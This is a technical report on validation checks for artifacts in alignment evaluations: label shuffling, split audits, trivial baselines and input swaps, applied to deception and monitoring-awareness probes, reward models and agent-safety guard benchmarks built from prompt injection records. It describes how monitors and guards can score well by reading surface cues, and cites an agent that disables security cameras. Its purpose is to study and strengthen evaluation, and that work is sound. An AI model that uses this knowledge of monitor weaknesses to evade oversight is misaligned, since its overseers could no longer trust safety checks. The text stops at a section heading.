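# Which Validation Checks Detect Which Artifacts in Alignment Evaluations

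## What an evaluation artifact is, and the checks used to find one

An alignment evaluation tests whether an AI system has some property relevant to its safety, such as honesty or a tendency to refuse harmful requests. The property evaluators want to measure is called the construct, a term that *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an audit of an AI safety benchmark, borrows from psychological testing. An evaluation artifact is a feature of the data, labels, metric or procedure that produces a score without the construct being present. For example, a lie detector could be right 95% of the time because every lie in its test set happened to be longer than every true statement. The figure would be correct, but it would not show that the detector can recognize lying.

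This report mostly covers three kinds of evaluation. A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that researchers train on a model's internal activations (the numbers a model computes while it processes text). They might run a few hundred true and false statements, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan", through a language model, record the activations at one layer, train a probe to separate the two groups, and test it on new statements. A reward model assigns a numerical score to a response to a prompt, and developers use it to train other models or to choose among their outputs. To evaluate a reward model, they take pairs of responses to the same prompt, such as "Canberra" and "Sydney" for the capital of Australia, and count how often the better response gets the higher score.

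A safety benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, for example a hundred requests for help with crimes, scored by the share that a model refuses. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 79% rely mainly or only on pass/fail proportions like this. A model that refuses every request, including harmless ones, would get a perfect score on this example. Whether that is a defect depends on what someone concludes from the score. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) states the standard view that a test is not valid or invalid in itself, and that only a particular reading of its scores, for a particular purpose, can be valid.

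### Annotation artifacts and shortcut learning

The modern vocabulary for evaluation artifacts comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails, contradicts or leaves open another (the hypothesis). For SNLI, a large dataset for this task, crowd workers read a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. They fell into habits, such as using negation to write contradictions. Given a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks on a loading dock, one worker wrote that she was not taking money for them. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained an off-the-shelf text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labeled 67.0% of SNLI correctly, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a more varied dataset, it labeled between 52% and 54%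 correctly, compared with about 35% for the same baseline.

They called such patterns annotation artifacts and pointed out that the distribution of items can be skewed even when every item is correct, so a person who reads the items one by one will not find the skew. The skew also inflated published results. The strongest of the three systems they retested scored 86.5% on the whole SNLI test set but 72.7% on the items that the hypothesis-only classifier had misclassified. Researchers are still working on the problem in the same dataset eight years later, for instance in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026).

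*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) groups these cases with similar ones from computer vision and animal psychology. It defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions. Its toy example is a network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners, so the network learned to classify by location. It did very well on new images with the same layout but no better than chance once the shapes moved. Shape, location and the number of white pixels all solve the original task, and no test on data from the same distribution can show which rule the network learned. Ordinary held-out accuracy is therefore a weak defence against shortcuts, and researchers need other checks.

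### Scores and chance levels

Accuracy is the share of items that a classifier gets right. Its chance level depends on the base rate, the proportion of positive items. If 90% of prompts are harmful, a classifier that always answers "harmful" is 90% accurate. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on positives and the accuracy on negatives, so a classifier that always gives the same answer scores 50%.

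AUROC is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive item above a random negative one. It needs no threshold and does not depend on the base rate. Random guessing gives 0.5. A value below 0.5 means the classifier tends to score negative items above positive ones. Such scores are still informative, because reversing scores with an AUROC of 0.2 gives an AUROC of 0.8.

F1 combines precision (the share of positive calls that are right) with recall (the share of actual positives that the classifier finds). From the counts of true positives, false positives and false negatives,

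$$F_1 = \frac{2\,tp}{2\,tp + fp + fn}.$$

People often forget that F1 has no fixed chance level. An uninformative classifier that labels every item positive has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the base rate $b$, so its F1 is $2b/(1+b)$: 0.10 when 5% of items are positive, 0.67 at 50% and 0.95 at 90%. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proved that labeling everything positive is the best policy under F1 for an uninformative classifier, whatever the base rate. An F1 of 0.9 therefore means little without the F1 of the all-positive classifier on the same data.

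### Three claims about a cue

Write an input as $x = (c, z, r)$. Here $c$ is the construct (whether the request really is harmful), $z$ is a cue, meaning an observable feature such as length or a tag that predicts the label without being the construct, and $r$ is everything else. The label $y$ is somebody's record of $c$. The system under test produces an output $f(x)$, and the evaluation score is the agreement between $f(x)$ and $y$ over a test set. That score is valid evidence about the construct only if $f$ depends on $c$. When $z$ and $c$ go together in the data, a system that uses $z$ alone can get the same score as one that uses $c$. (The notation is tidier than the world. Harmfulness is no separable piece of a sentence, and an edit to one part tends to disturb the others.)

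Three claims about a cue often get merged:

- The cue predicts the label: a crude rule based only on $z$ recovers $y$ better than chance. This is a fact about the dataset, and no system need be involved.
- The system's decisions correlate with the cue: $f(x)$ differs on average between items with the cue and items without it.
- The system uses the cue: changing only $z$, with $c$ and $r$ fixed, changes $f(x)$.

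Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations*, built an audit around this ladder. Their rule is that a result on one rung is a reason to run the next test but does not establish the next conclusion. The step people get wrong is the one from correlation to use. If harmful prompts are longer than harmless ones, a perfect harm detector will flag long prompts more often even though it does not use length. One model they tested blocked safe actions with a certain tag about ten percentage points more often than safe actions without it, yet showed no net change in blocking when they rewrote the tag.

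Each standard check breaks one link, which may be between label and input, training set and test set, one part of the input and another, or the data and its source. A check can detect only artifacts that depend on the link it breaks.

### Label shuffling and the split audit

In label shuffling, a researcher repeatedly reassigns the labels at random, reruns the whole procedure and records the score. This gives the distribution of scores to expect when there is no signal in the labels. If $k$ of $B$ shuffled runs do at least as well as the real one, the p-value is $(1+k)/(1+B)$. The check matters most when there is little data. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) trained probes with 8,192 inputs on only 100 examples. A probe in that setting fits its training data perfectly whether or not there is any signal, so the paper reran the whole procedure 200 times per layer. The reruns have to include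 any selection step. If the researcher reports the best layer, the score for each shuffled run must also come from that run's best layer, as in *Excess Separability* (2026).

A score that fails this check is no better than luck and selection could produce. If it passes, the inputs carry some information about the labels, but that information could concern the construct or a cue, because shuffling breaks the labels' link to both. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.77 for probes for correct medical answers. With shuffled labels, the same probes averaged 0.488, though the best layer reached 0.622 in one case, which gives a fair idea of how far selection alone can raise a score. The paper concludes that the probes respond to correctness and not to spurious structure, but the check does not support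 this, since a probe that responded only to answer length would also pass. In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), probes on five models consistently beat their shuffled-label controls, but at some layers they did not beat a classifier that had only the words of the scenario.

A split audit looks for leakage. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) defines leakage as a spurious relationship between inputs and target that arises from how researchers collected, sampled or processed the data. It collects reports of leakage from 17 fields, affecting 329 papers. The auditor checks whether duplicates, templates, domains or sources occur on both sides of the train-test split, then re-tests with whole groups held out. Safety data are prone to leakage because of how they are built. In the dataset behind *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026),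 16 models answered every adversarial question, so a random split by row would repeatedly put the same question on both sides. The paper instead assigns all rows with the same question to one side.

A pass means that recognising particular items or groups does not explain the score. A drop under group holdout suggests that it did, but the held-out groups may simply be harder. Medical researchers debated this problem over datasets with many recordings per patient. To settle it, Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures*, shuffled the diagnoses patient by patient and kept the leaky split, in which the same patient's recordings appear in both training and test data. A classifier that still beats chance must be recognising patients, since the diagnoses are now random. Shuffling record by record destroys both the disease signal and the patient signal,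 so it cannot tell them apart.

### Baselines that lack the ability

A trivial baseline is a rule too simple to have the ability being measured. A constant baseline gives the same answer to every item, and a lexical baseline uses only word counts, a keyword list or a length threshold. If such a rule scores close to the system under test, the evaluation fails because a system can get a similar score without the ability, though the system under test may still be doing the task properly. If the rule scores near chance, the researcher can exclude that rule as an explanation for a high score.

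A partial-input baseline is a new model trained and tested on only part of each item, such as the answer without the question. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, showed that a dataset can contain artifacts even when this baseline scores low. They added one code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis, chosen so that only the pair revealed the label. A model given only one half could do no better than chance, but a model given both could score perfectly without understanding a sentence. The real SNLI dataset had a milder version of this problem. Adding just the last noun of the premise raised a hypothesis-only model's score from 70.1% to 74.6%.

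A high score on a partial-input baseline shows that a system could ignore the rest of the input, but not whether it does. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, took items that a model could solve without the context and rewrote the context so that the right answer changed. A model trained on the data with artifacts and given the full input got 75% or more of the edited items right for seven of the eight kinds of label change. For the eighth, neutral to entailment, it got 42% right, so the title slightly overstates the result.

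### Swapping inputs

Input swapping addresses that question. The researcher replaces or reorders part of the input and measures how the output changes. The output should change when the edit alters the construct being measured, and stay the same when the edit alters only surface features. If either expectation fails, the result is direct evidence about the system, provided that the edit changed exactly what the researcher intended. Only direct evidence supports a claim that the system uses an artifact. A pass applies only to the edits tried. For systems whose answers vary from run to run, Demirkiran and Ernstberger interleave repeated calls and add a placebo edit that changes only formatting.

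The check can also pass because the edit never reaches the scored prompt. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, found that one of their own formatting edits wrote to a field that the scorer did not use. On two benchmarks, all of those edits left the scored prompt identical to the original, so the results looked perfectly stable. They caught the error by comparing the prompts the scorer received.

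### Held-out sources and designed test sets

A held-out source or generator is a dataset, author or language model that supplied test data but no training data. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia classifier that had learned to identify hospitals, partly from a metal token visible on the X-rays, and combined this with each hospital's pneumonia rate. It did well on hospitals in its training data and badly on new ones. A drop on a held-out source means either that the score depended on something specific to the training sources or that the new source is harder. A pass shows that the learned rule transfers, but the rule may still rely on a cue that the sources share. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that hypothesis-only classifiers trained on text from one language model did much better on text from other language models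 than on human-written SNLI, which suggests that different models produce similar cues.

Held-out sources can also introduce a new artifact. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) trains jailbreak detectors on four sources and tests them on five others, but 97% of the test items are jailbreaks. A detector that labels every item a jailbreak would therefore get an F1 of about 0.98.

A crossed design varies the construct and a suspected cue independently, in every combination. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) crosses a prompt's context (test or real use) with its format (benchmark-style or casual), which earlier datasets had not separated. If the output follows the cue when the construct is fixed, the system fails. If the output follows the construct when the cue is fixed, that cue does not explain the score, but other cues that were not crossed still might.

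In a counter-correlated test, the cue points to the opposite label from the one it predicts in training. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) used a language model to reword harmless instructions so that one or two words sounded violent or criminal but the request stayed the same. The word limit was necessary because, without it, the model added many violent words or changed the request. A score below chance on such a test means that the cue outweighs the construct, while a score that stays high means that this particular cue does not outweigh the construct at the strength tested.

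### Nine classes of artifact

The artifacts that these checks look for fall into nine classes, which can overlap in a single evaluation.

| Class | What produces the score | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Chance and selection | Luck in a small sample, or the choice of the best of many layers or thresholds | A probe's best layer beats 0.5 on random labels |
| Leakage across splits | Information about test items that enters training | One question occurs in both halves with different answers |
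| Base rate and metric | A lopsided label balance under a metric that rewards constant answers | "Always harmful" earns an F1 of 0.95 |
| Surface cue | An observable feature such as length, a word or a tag | Harmful prompts contain more violent words |
| Source or generator signature | Traces of the dataset, author or model that supplied an item | All the deceptive texts come from one language model |
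| Ignored input | A part of the item that suffices without the rest | A reward model ranks the answers correctly without the question |
| Shared confound | A cue that goes with the label in every available dataset, held-out ones included | Every dataset of lies also contains instructions to lie |
| Label aliasing | Two candidate labels that agree on all the training data | The true answer is always the one that the instructions demand |
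| Wrong label | Labels that fail to record the construct | A biased sentence counts as the correct answer |

Shared confounds and label aliasing are closely related. A confound can be imperfect, leaving a few items where the cue and the construct disagree for a researcher to examine, but aliasing leaves no such items. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) defines aliasing as complete agreement of the candidate labels on the data used for fitting, so a probe trained for one label gets exactly the supervision it would get for the other.

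Wrong labels are a different problem because $y$ itself does not track $c$, so a perfect system loses points. Li and colleagues give an example from CrowS-Pairs, a test of social bias built from pairs of sentences, where a generic multiple-choice loader treats the stereotyped sentence in each pair as the right answer.

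## Shuffled labels: probes that score well by chance or by selection

A probe can score well even when there is nothing to learn, either because the test set is small enough for luck to matter or because the researcher trained many probes and reported only the best. Label shuffling detects both problems. The researcher reruns the whole analysis on $m$ random shuffles of the labels, choosing the best layer or probe again each time. If $b$ of these runs match or beat the score on the real labels, the p-value is $(b+1)/(m+1)$.

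The formula holds because, if the inputs carry no information about the labels, the real labeling is just one more random labeling. The real score is then equally likely to land in any of the $m+1$ places in a ranking of all the scores, so the probability that $b$ or fewer shuffles beat it is $(b+1)/(m+1)$. Many researchers use $b/m$ instead, which can be zero. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, show that using $b/m$ usually produces too many false positives. With 20 shuffles and a 5% threshold, their formula puts the true false positive rate at 2/21, or 9.5%. They also describe a study that tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each. Even if no gene has any effect, about 30 get a p-value of exactly zero, and no correction for multiple testing can remove those.

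With $m$ shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(m+1)$, which matters when a researcher tests each layer separately. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) used 100 shuffles, so no layer's p-value could fall below about 0.01, and none could have reached significance after correction. The paper calls the check uninformative at that resolution. With 30 layers and the simplest correction (dividing the 5% threshold by 30), a researcher would need at least 599 shuffles. Taking the best layer inside each shuffle avoids the problem because it leaves only one test.

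### Selection has to happen inside the shuffle

Suppose a researcher trains 16 probes that have learned nothing and tests each on 100 items, half of them positive. Each probe gets about 50 right, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{100 \times 0.5 \times 0.5} = 5$. The largest of 16 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected best accuracy is

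$$50\% + 1.77 \times 5\% \approx 59\%.$$

A useless probe chosen in advance gets 59 or more of 100 items right only 4.4% of the time, so a score of 59% looks significant at the usual 5% level. But the best of 16 useless probes scores that high 52% of the time. To keep false positives under 5% when picking the best of 16, the researcher would have to require at least 65 correct answers.

Now consider what shuffling does here. If the researcher picks the winner first and then shuffles the labels for that probe alone, the p-value comes out near 0.04 and the artifact goes undetected. If every shuffle also picks its own best of 16, about half of the shuffles match the real score and the p-value is about 0.5. (Real probes at neighboring layers tend to make similar mistakes, so 16 of them amount to fewer than 16 independent tries. Shuffling allows for this automatically, because it reruns the same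 layers on the same items.)

Alve (2026), in *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation*, measured the effect of repeating model selection in each label shuffle, using simulated health-sensor data from 40 people with labels unrelated to the data. When the analysis chose among eight candidate models and the shuffles reran only the winner, 24% of the simulated studies produced a significant result. When each shuffle repeated the search, 4% did. These rates are rough because each comes from 25 to 30 simulated studies, but the shuffled scores show why they differ. Repeating the search raised the 95th percentile of those scores from an AUROC of 0.667 to 0.719, so a researcher who skips it compares the real score with a threshold about 0.05 too low. Alve also points out that shuffling cannot correct for choices a researcher made informally after seeing earlier results, since nobody can rerun those.

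With small datasets, probes can score surprisingly high through chance and selection alone. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, trained probes on four Polish language models to tell famous athletes from invented ones, with 42 names in each group. The best-layer probes reached AUROCs of 0.99 to 1.00. With labels shuffled and the best layer chosen again after each shuffle, the 95th percentile of AUROC was between 0.72 and 0.74, partly because the scoring rule counts a reversed ranking as a success and so turns an AUROC of 0.3 into 0.7. The real scores are well above that range, so chance and layer selection do not explain them.

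Some probes in the same study fail the check. Brzezinka tried to predict which of the 42 famous athletes a model would describe correctly. In five of the eleven usable combinations of model and grading rule, the probe did no better than a single shuffled run. One of these probes had an AUROC of 0.81, which many readers would consider decent, but its shuffled run scored 0.87. The model got only five athletes wrong under that grading rule, and some layer will nearly always separate so few items from the rest.

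A probe can have a small p-value and still score poorly. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, looked for a direction in a small language model's activations that separates true statements from false ones, and chose the best of 29 layers. On 45 pairs of well-known facts, the AUROC was 0.938. Vicidomini then randomly swapped the true and false labels within pairs and repeated the layer scan, 200 times. The shuffled runs averaged 0.588 and none reached 0.938, so the p-value was 1/201. On a mixed set of 250 harder pairs, the AUROC was only 0.638, but the p-value was again 1/201. This is the smallest p-value that 200 shuffles can give, yet the second direction would make a poor lie detector.

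### Choosing on one half, testing on the other

Another way to handle selection is to choose the probe on one half of the data and score it on the other, which measures the selection effect directly. Over 200 random splits, Brzezinka's probes averaged between 0.977 and 0.993 on the half not used to choose the layer, so selection had added very little to their scores.

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, used split halves to test whether the best-scoring probe stays the best. They trained 16 deception probes on the model Gemma 2 9B, each from a pair of honest and dishonest instructions aimed at one type of deception, such as bluffing or concealment. Picking the best of the 16 on each of ten test datasets gave an average AUROC of 0.797, compared with 0.689 for a generic deception probe and 0.721 for a single probe chosen beforehand on separate data. Because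 they picked the best probes using the test data, as in the worked example, the gain could have been luck.

The choice of the best probe was mostly not due to chance. The probe that ranked first on one half of a dataset ranked first on the other half 45% of the time, against 6.25% by chance, and in the top three 67% of the time, against 19% by chance. The average rank correlation between halves was 0.69. On one dataset, where the instructions told the model to deceive, the same probe ranked first all ten times. On another, where overall scores were low, the rank correlation was just 0.20, and the choice of probe looks close to arbitrary. These figures concern ranks, so they don't show how much of the gain from 0.689 to 0.797 would remain on data that wasn't used to choose the probe. Both halves also come from the same dataset, so a probe that responds to some cue in that dataset would rank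 first on both.

### Control tasks and random projections

The control task is a related check that is easily confused with label shuffling. Hewitt and Liang used it in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) to test whether a probe finds grammar in a model's activations or learns the grammar task by itself. They trained probes to read parts of speech from ELMo, a language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it fixed, so "dog" might be an adverb in every sentence. A probe can learn this only by recognizing each word and memorizing its label. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

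| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes look equally good on the real task, but the neural network can memorize almost any labeling of words, so its 97.3% is weaker evidence about ELMo. Ordinary shuffling, which gives every occurrence of a word its own random label, would not have revealed this. Nothing would carry over from training to test data, so both probes would score at chance on held-out items. Hewitt and Liang make the same distinction and randomize by word type rather than by example.

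The distinction has since blurred. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes a control task as assigning random labels to inputs, and says high selectivity means the representation encodes the target property. But if each input gets its own random label, selectivity on held-out data is just accuracy minus chance. A probe that reads sentence length could also have high selectivity under either definition. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises doubts about the original version too. It tested a method that scored 74.48% on a control task, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the conflict to the assumption that a representation cannot itself contain what the random task requires.

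A random-projection control multiplies the activations by a random matrix to reduce them to a few features, and trains the probe on those. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* used it alongside shuffled-label and text-only controls. Its probes read five factors that people consider when they assign blame, such as whether someone acted on purpose or had a duty to prevent harm. For these two factors, balanced accuracy approached 90% in the larger models, against about 50% with shuffled labels. The probes generally did worse on 64 random features than on the full activations. The paper describes this as a comparison with compressed data, not a chance baseline, since 64 random mixtures still carry plenty of information about the label. The text-only control is the most relevant to whether the probes read anything deeper than wording, and its results were the least uniform. The probes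 beat it at most layers in three of the five models but showed no consistent advantage in the other two.

Comparing a probe with random directions in activation space can be a stricter test. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* did this and found that many of its probes did no better than random directions. Even AUROCs of 0.18 and 0.22, which look like strong reversed rankings, were within the range that random directions produced.

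### Why a confounded probe passes

Shuffling cannot tell a probe that reads the construct from one that reads a cue. To prove this for the extreme case, let the construct, the cue and the label agree on every item, so that $c_i = z_i = y_i$. Write $T(u, y)$ for the score that the whole procedure produces when the activations supply the feature $u$ and the labels are $y$. One model supplies only the construct, $u = c$, and another supplies only the cue, $u = z$. Because $c$ and $z$ are the same list of values, the real scores are equal, and for every shuffle $\pi$,

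$$T(c, \pi y) = T(z, \pi y).$$

The count $b$ is therefore the same for both models, and so is the p-value, no matter how many shuffles the researcher runs. The p-value will also be tiny, because with 20 items, half of them positive, only two of the 184,756 ways to assign the labels (the original and its mirror image) match the feature perfectly.

Partial confounds also pass the shuffled-label test, given enough data. The test's null hypothesis is that the inputs and labels are independent (*Classifier Selection with Permutation Tests*, 2017). Any cue that predicts the label makes this hypothesis false, so rejecting it is correct, but treating the rejection as evidence for the construct is a mistake. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) avoids this mistake by limiting its conclusion to "label dependence", and Alve warns that the test does not rule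 out features that serve as proxies for the label. Shuffling would not catch cues such as prompt format in evaluation-awareness datasets or violent words in harmful prompts.

In 2026 a researcher described on a forum a probe meant to detect whether a model believes that someone is monitoring it. The probe separated monitored from unmonitored prompts with an AUROC of 1.00, which would pass any shuffling test given a reasonable number of held-out items. But a single tag in the prompt, which marked the user as free tier, set the condition. When the researcher deleted the tag, the AUROC fell to 0.50. Deleting a random span of the same length left it at 0.88, so the editing alone did not cause the drop.

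The researcher concluded that the probe was detecting the tag. That is plausible, but the deletion does not quite prove it. Deleting the tag also removed the model's way of inferring that it was being monitored, so a probe that detected the model's belief about monitoring should have dropped to 0.50 too. A better test would convey the monitoring in different words, without the tag. The other checks were no more decisive. Pushing the activations along the probe's direction changed the model's behavior no more than pushing them in a random direction, but that behavior hardly ever occurred, and the researcher called the result inconclusive.

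Researchers can test whether a known cue explains a probe's score by shuffling labels only among items that share the same value of that cue. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict whether a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will produce the right answer when patched into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well using position alone. The paper therefore shuffles labels among states at the same position. All 50 of its main probes still beat the shuffled versions, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in one model and 0.263 in the other, so position alone does not explain their scores.

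Shuffling labels among items with the same cue works only if the label varies among those items. In the monitoring-awareness data, the label depends entirely on whether the prompt has the tag. Shuffling within the tagged and untagged groups therefore leaves every label unchanged, so every shuffled run repeats the real one and the p-value is 1 regardless of what the probe detects.

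## Agent-safety benchmarks: constant answers and leaking splits

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as an email account or a payment system. Some agent-safety benchmarks test how an agent behaves. Others test whether a model can recognize unsafe behavior in a record of an agent's actions. A guard, which is a model that checks an agent's actions and blocks the unsafe ones, needs this ability. A model could score well on these benchmarks by giving the same answer every time. This is a more basic worry than choosing the best of many probes, which is rarely a problem here because most models are tested without any training on the benchmarks.

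### What a record is and who labels it

*R-Judge* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2024) contains 569 records of agents at work in settings such as finance, web browsing and smart homes. Each record contains a user's instruction, then the agent's thoughts and actions and the environment's responses. In one record, the user asks the agent to turn off the electrical devices when leaving home, and the agent turns off the security cameras too. Trained annotators labeled every record safe or unsafe and checked the labels. Nearly three quarters of the records come from an older dataset of prompt injection attacks, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read.

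*ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) introduces datasets in which each record is a single step, consisting of a tool call the agent is about to make, the user's request, the earlier steps and descriptions of the available tools. AgentDojo-Traj has 1,220 steps from AgentDojo, a test environment for prompt injection. AgentHarm-Traj has 731 steps from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests with harmless ones for comparison.

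The labels in these two datasets mostly follow from rules. In AgentHarm-Traj, every step for a harmless request is labeled safe. For a harmful request, calls to tools that human experts consider harmful are labeled unsafe, and all other calls, such as a web search, are labeled "potentially unsafe". The main results count both as unsafe, so the label depends only on the request, and a guard could get every label right without looking at the action. In AgentDojo-Traj, GPT-4o sorted the tools by whether they served the user's task or the attacker's. Calls for the user's task are labeled safe. Calls for the attacker's task are labeled unsafe if they changed something in the environment, and Mou and colleagues dropped the rest as ambiguous. Labels made this way should be predictable from the tool's name.

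### The F1 of "always unsafe"

R-Judge ranks models by F1, and *ToolSafe* reports it alongside accuracy and recall. If a share $p$ of items is unsafe, labeling every item unsafe gives an F1 of $2p/(1+p)$, which is always higher than a coin flip's $2p/(1+2p)$. On R-Judge, where 52.7% of records are unsafe, this constant answer scores 0.690 and a coin flip scores 0.513. Yuan and colleagues used the coin flip as their reference score. Llama-2-13b beat it with an F1 of 0.548, but it correctly labeled only 65% of the unsafe records and 20% of the safe ones, so its balanced accuracy was 0.43, which is worse than guessing. Of the 11 models they tested, only GPT-4o beat the constant answer.

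*Safety, or Just Capability?*, a July 2026 audit, reran R-Judge on newer models, using the 571 records in the released files. Five of the 21 models with usable output had F1 scores between 0.30 and 0.57, below the constant answer's 0.690, although all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent. F1 also hides large differences among models that score above the constant answer. OpenAI's o3-mini labeled 97% of the safe records as safe, while Llama-3.1-8B did so for only 4%, yet o3-mini's F1 was 0.702 and Llama's published figures imply roughly 0.70. Their balanced accuracies were 0.76 and 0.52, respectively.

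Label shuffling would expose a model that always answers "unsafe". Shuffling does not change the number of unsafe items, so every shuffled run would give exactly 0.690, for a p-value of 1. But it is easier to compute the model's score directly as $2p/(1+p)$, where $p$ is the share of unsafe items, and this also shows how much of a respectable score a model can get without distinguishing safe items from unsafe ones.

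On AgentHarm-Traj, 525 of the 731 steps are unsafe, so the constant answer gets an F1 of 0.836 with a balanced accuracy of 0.500. Four of the eight guards that Mou and colleagues tested scored lower than that. Comparing F1 across datasets is also risky, as GPT-4o's results show. (ASB-Traj, another of their datasets, comes from a benchmark called Agent Security Bench. The balanced accuracies follow from the published accuracy and recall figures, or from recall and specificity for R-Judge.)

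| Dataset | Share unsafe | F1 of "always unsafe" | GPT-4o's F1 | GPT-4o's balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm-Traj | 71.8% | 0.836 | 0.848 | 0.59 |
| R-Judge | 52.7% | 0.690 | 0.745 | 0.68 |
| ASB-Traj | 48.4% | 0.653 | 0.630 | 0.66 |
| AgentDojo-Traj | 28.9% | 0.448 | 0.566 | 0.69 |

GPT-4o has its highest F1 on the dataset where its balanced accuracy is lowest. Mou and colleagues concluded that most guards handle malicious requests well but do much worse under prompt injection, citing GPT-4o's drop in F1 from 0.848 on AgentHarm-Traj to 0.630 on ASB-Traj. But GPT-4o's balanced accuracy is higher on ASB-Traj than on AgentHarm-Traj. The conclusion holds for some other guards, such as Llama Guard 3, whose balanced accuracy falls from 0.82 on AgentHarm-Traj to 0.59 on AgentDojo-Traj.

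The constant answer's F1 can also differ between versions of a dataset that share a name. *StepGuard* (2026) uses the AgentHarm steps but drops the potentially unsafe ones. By Mou and colleagues' counts, that leaves 210 unsafe and 206 safe steps, so the constant answer gets an F1 of 0.671. Keeping all 731 steps but counting the potentially unsafe ones as safe lowers the F1 to 0.446.

### Looking up the name of the tool

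Demirkiran and Ernstberger tested whether tool names alone predict the labels in AgentDojo-Traj. They built a lookup table that gives each test step the most common training label for its tool. If the tool did not appear in training, the lookup answers "safe", the most common label overall. They first split the data into five parts that mixed all the domains, keeping steps from the same interaction together. The lookup got an F1 of 0.901 and a balanced accuracy of 0.925, which is possible because 40 of the 51 tools have the same label every time they appear. The lookup would easily pass a label-shuffling test, since tool names do predict these labels.

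They then held out each of AgentDojo's four domains (banking, travel, workspace and Slack) in turn, building the table from the other three and testing it on the held-out one. F1 fell to 0.495 and balanced accuracy to 0.658.

Most of the drop occurs because most steps use tools the lookup has not seen in other domains, rather than because the same tools have different labels in different domains. Only 211 of the 1,220 steps (17.3%) use a tool that also appears in another domain. For the other 1,009 steps, the lookup could only answer "safe", so it missed all 209 unsafe ones, which make up nearly all of its 215 misses. The F1 of 0.495 is therefore weak evidence of how hard the held-out domains are, or of how a guard that reads tool descriptions would do there.

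The 211 steps with familiar tools are a better test of whether the labels carry over, and the labels mostly don't. The lookup's F1 on these steps was 0.797, slightly below the 0.808 from always answering "unsafe", which is the correct label for 67.8% of them. Its balanced accuracy was 0.508. The sample is small, with only 68 safe steps.

A guard trained on a random part of AgentDojo-Traj and tested on the rest can thus be expected to score about 0.90 from memorized tool names alone. Such memorization does not explain the 0.862 that Mou and colleagues report for their guard, TS-Guard, because they trained it on other sources. They also checked for leakage by comparing the text of test and training steps, and found almost no close matches. That check suits their split, but it cannot detect a link between tools and labels within the test set.

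### Counting steps or interactions

The steps in AgentHarm-Traj come from 72 harmful interactions, which contribute an average of 7.29 steps each, and 125 harmless ones, which contribute an average of 1.65. When Demirkiran and Ernstberger weighted each interaction equally, TS-Guard's F1 fell from 0.902 to 0.719, while its balanced accuracy rose from 0.754 to 0.776.

The guard's decisions are identical in both calculations. It catches about 97% of unsafe steps under either weighting and wrongly flags a little under half of the safe ones. But safe items make up 28% of the total when steps count equally and 63% when interactions do, so false alarms lower the guard's precision more under the second weighting. The constant answer's score falls even more, from 0.836 to 0.535.

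*Agent in a Bottle* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents can build cheap tools for repetitive tasks, handles differing baselines by reporting the share of the gap between a trivial baseline and a perfect score that a system closes:

$$\text{relative gain} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{baseline}}.$$

By this measure, TS-Guard closes about 40% of the gap under either weighting. The close agreement is partly luck, but the calculation shows that most of the fall from 0.902 to 0.719 comes from the change in the mix of items. Rescaling would not fix F1 on R-Judge, where o3-mini would close only 4% of the gap despite a balanced accuracy of 0.76.

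Both ways of counting are valid. Counting steps estimates how many tool calls a guard will misjudge, provided that real traffic has a similar mix, while counting interactions estimates how many users' tasks the guard handles correctly.

### A predictive cue need not be used

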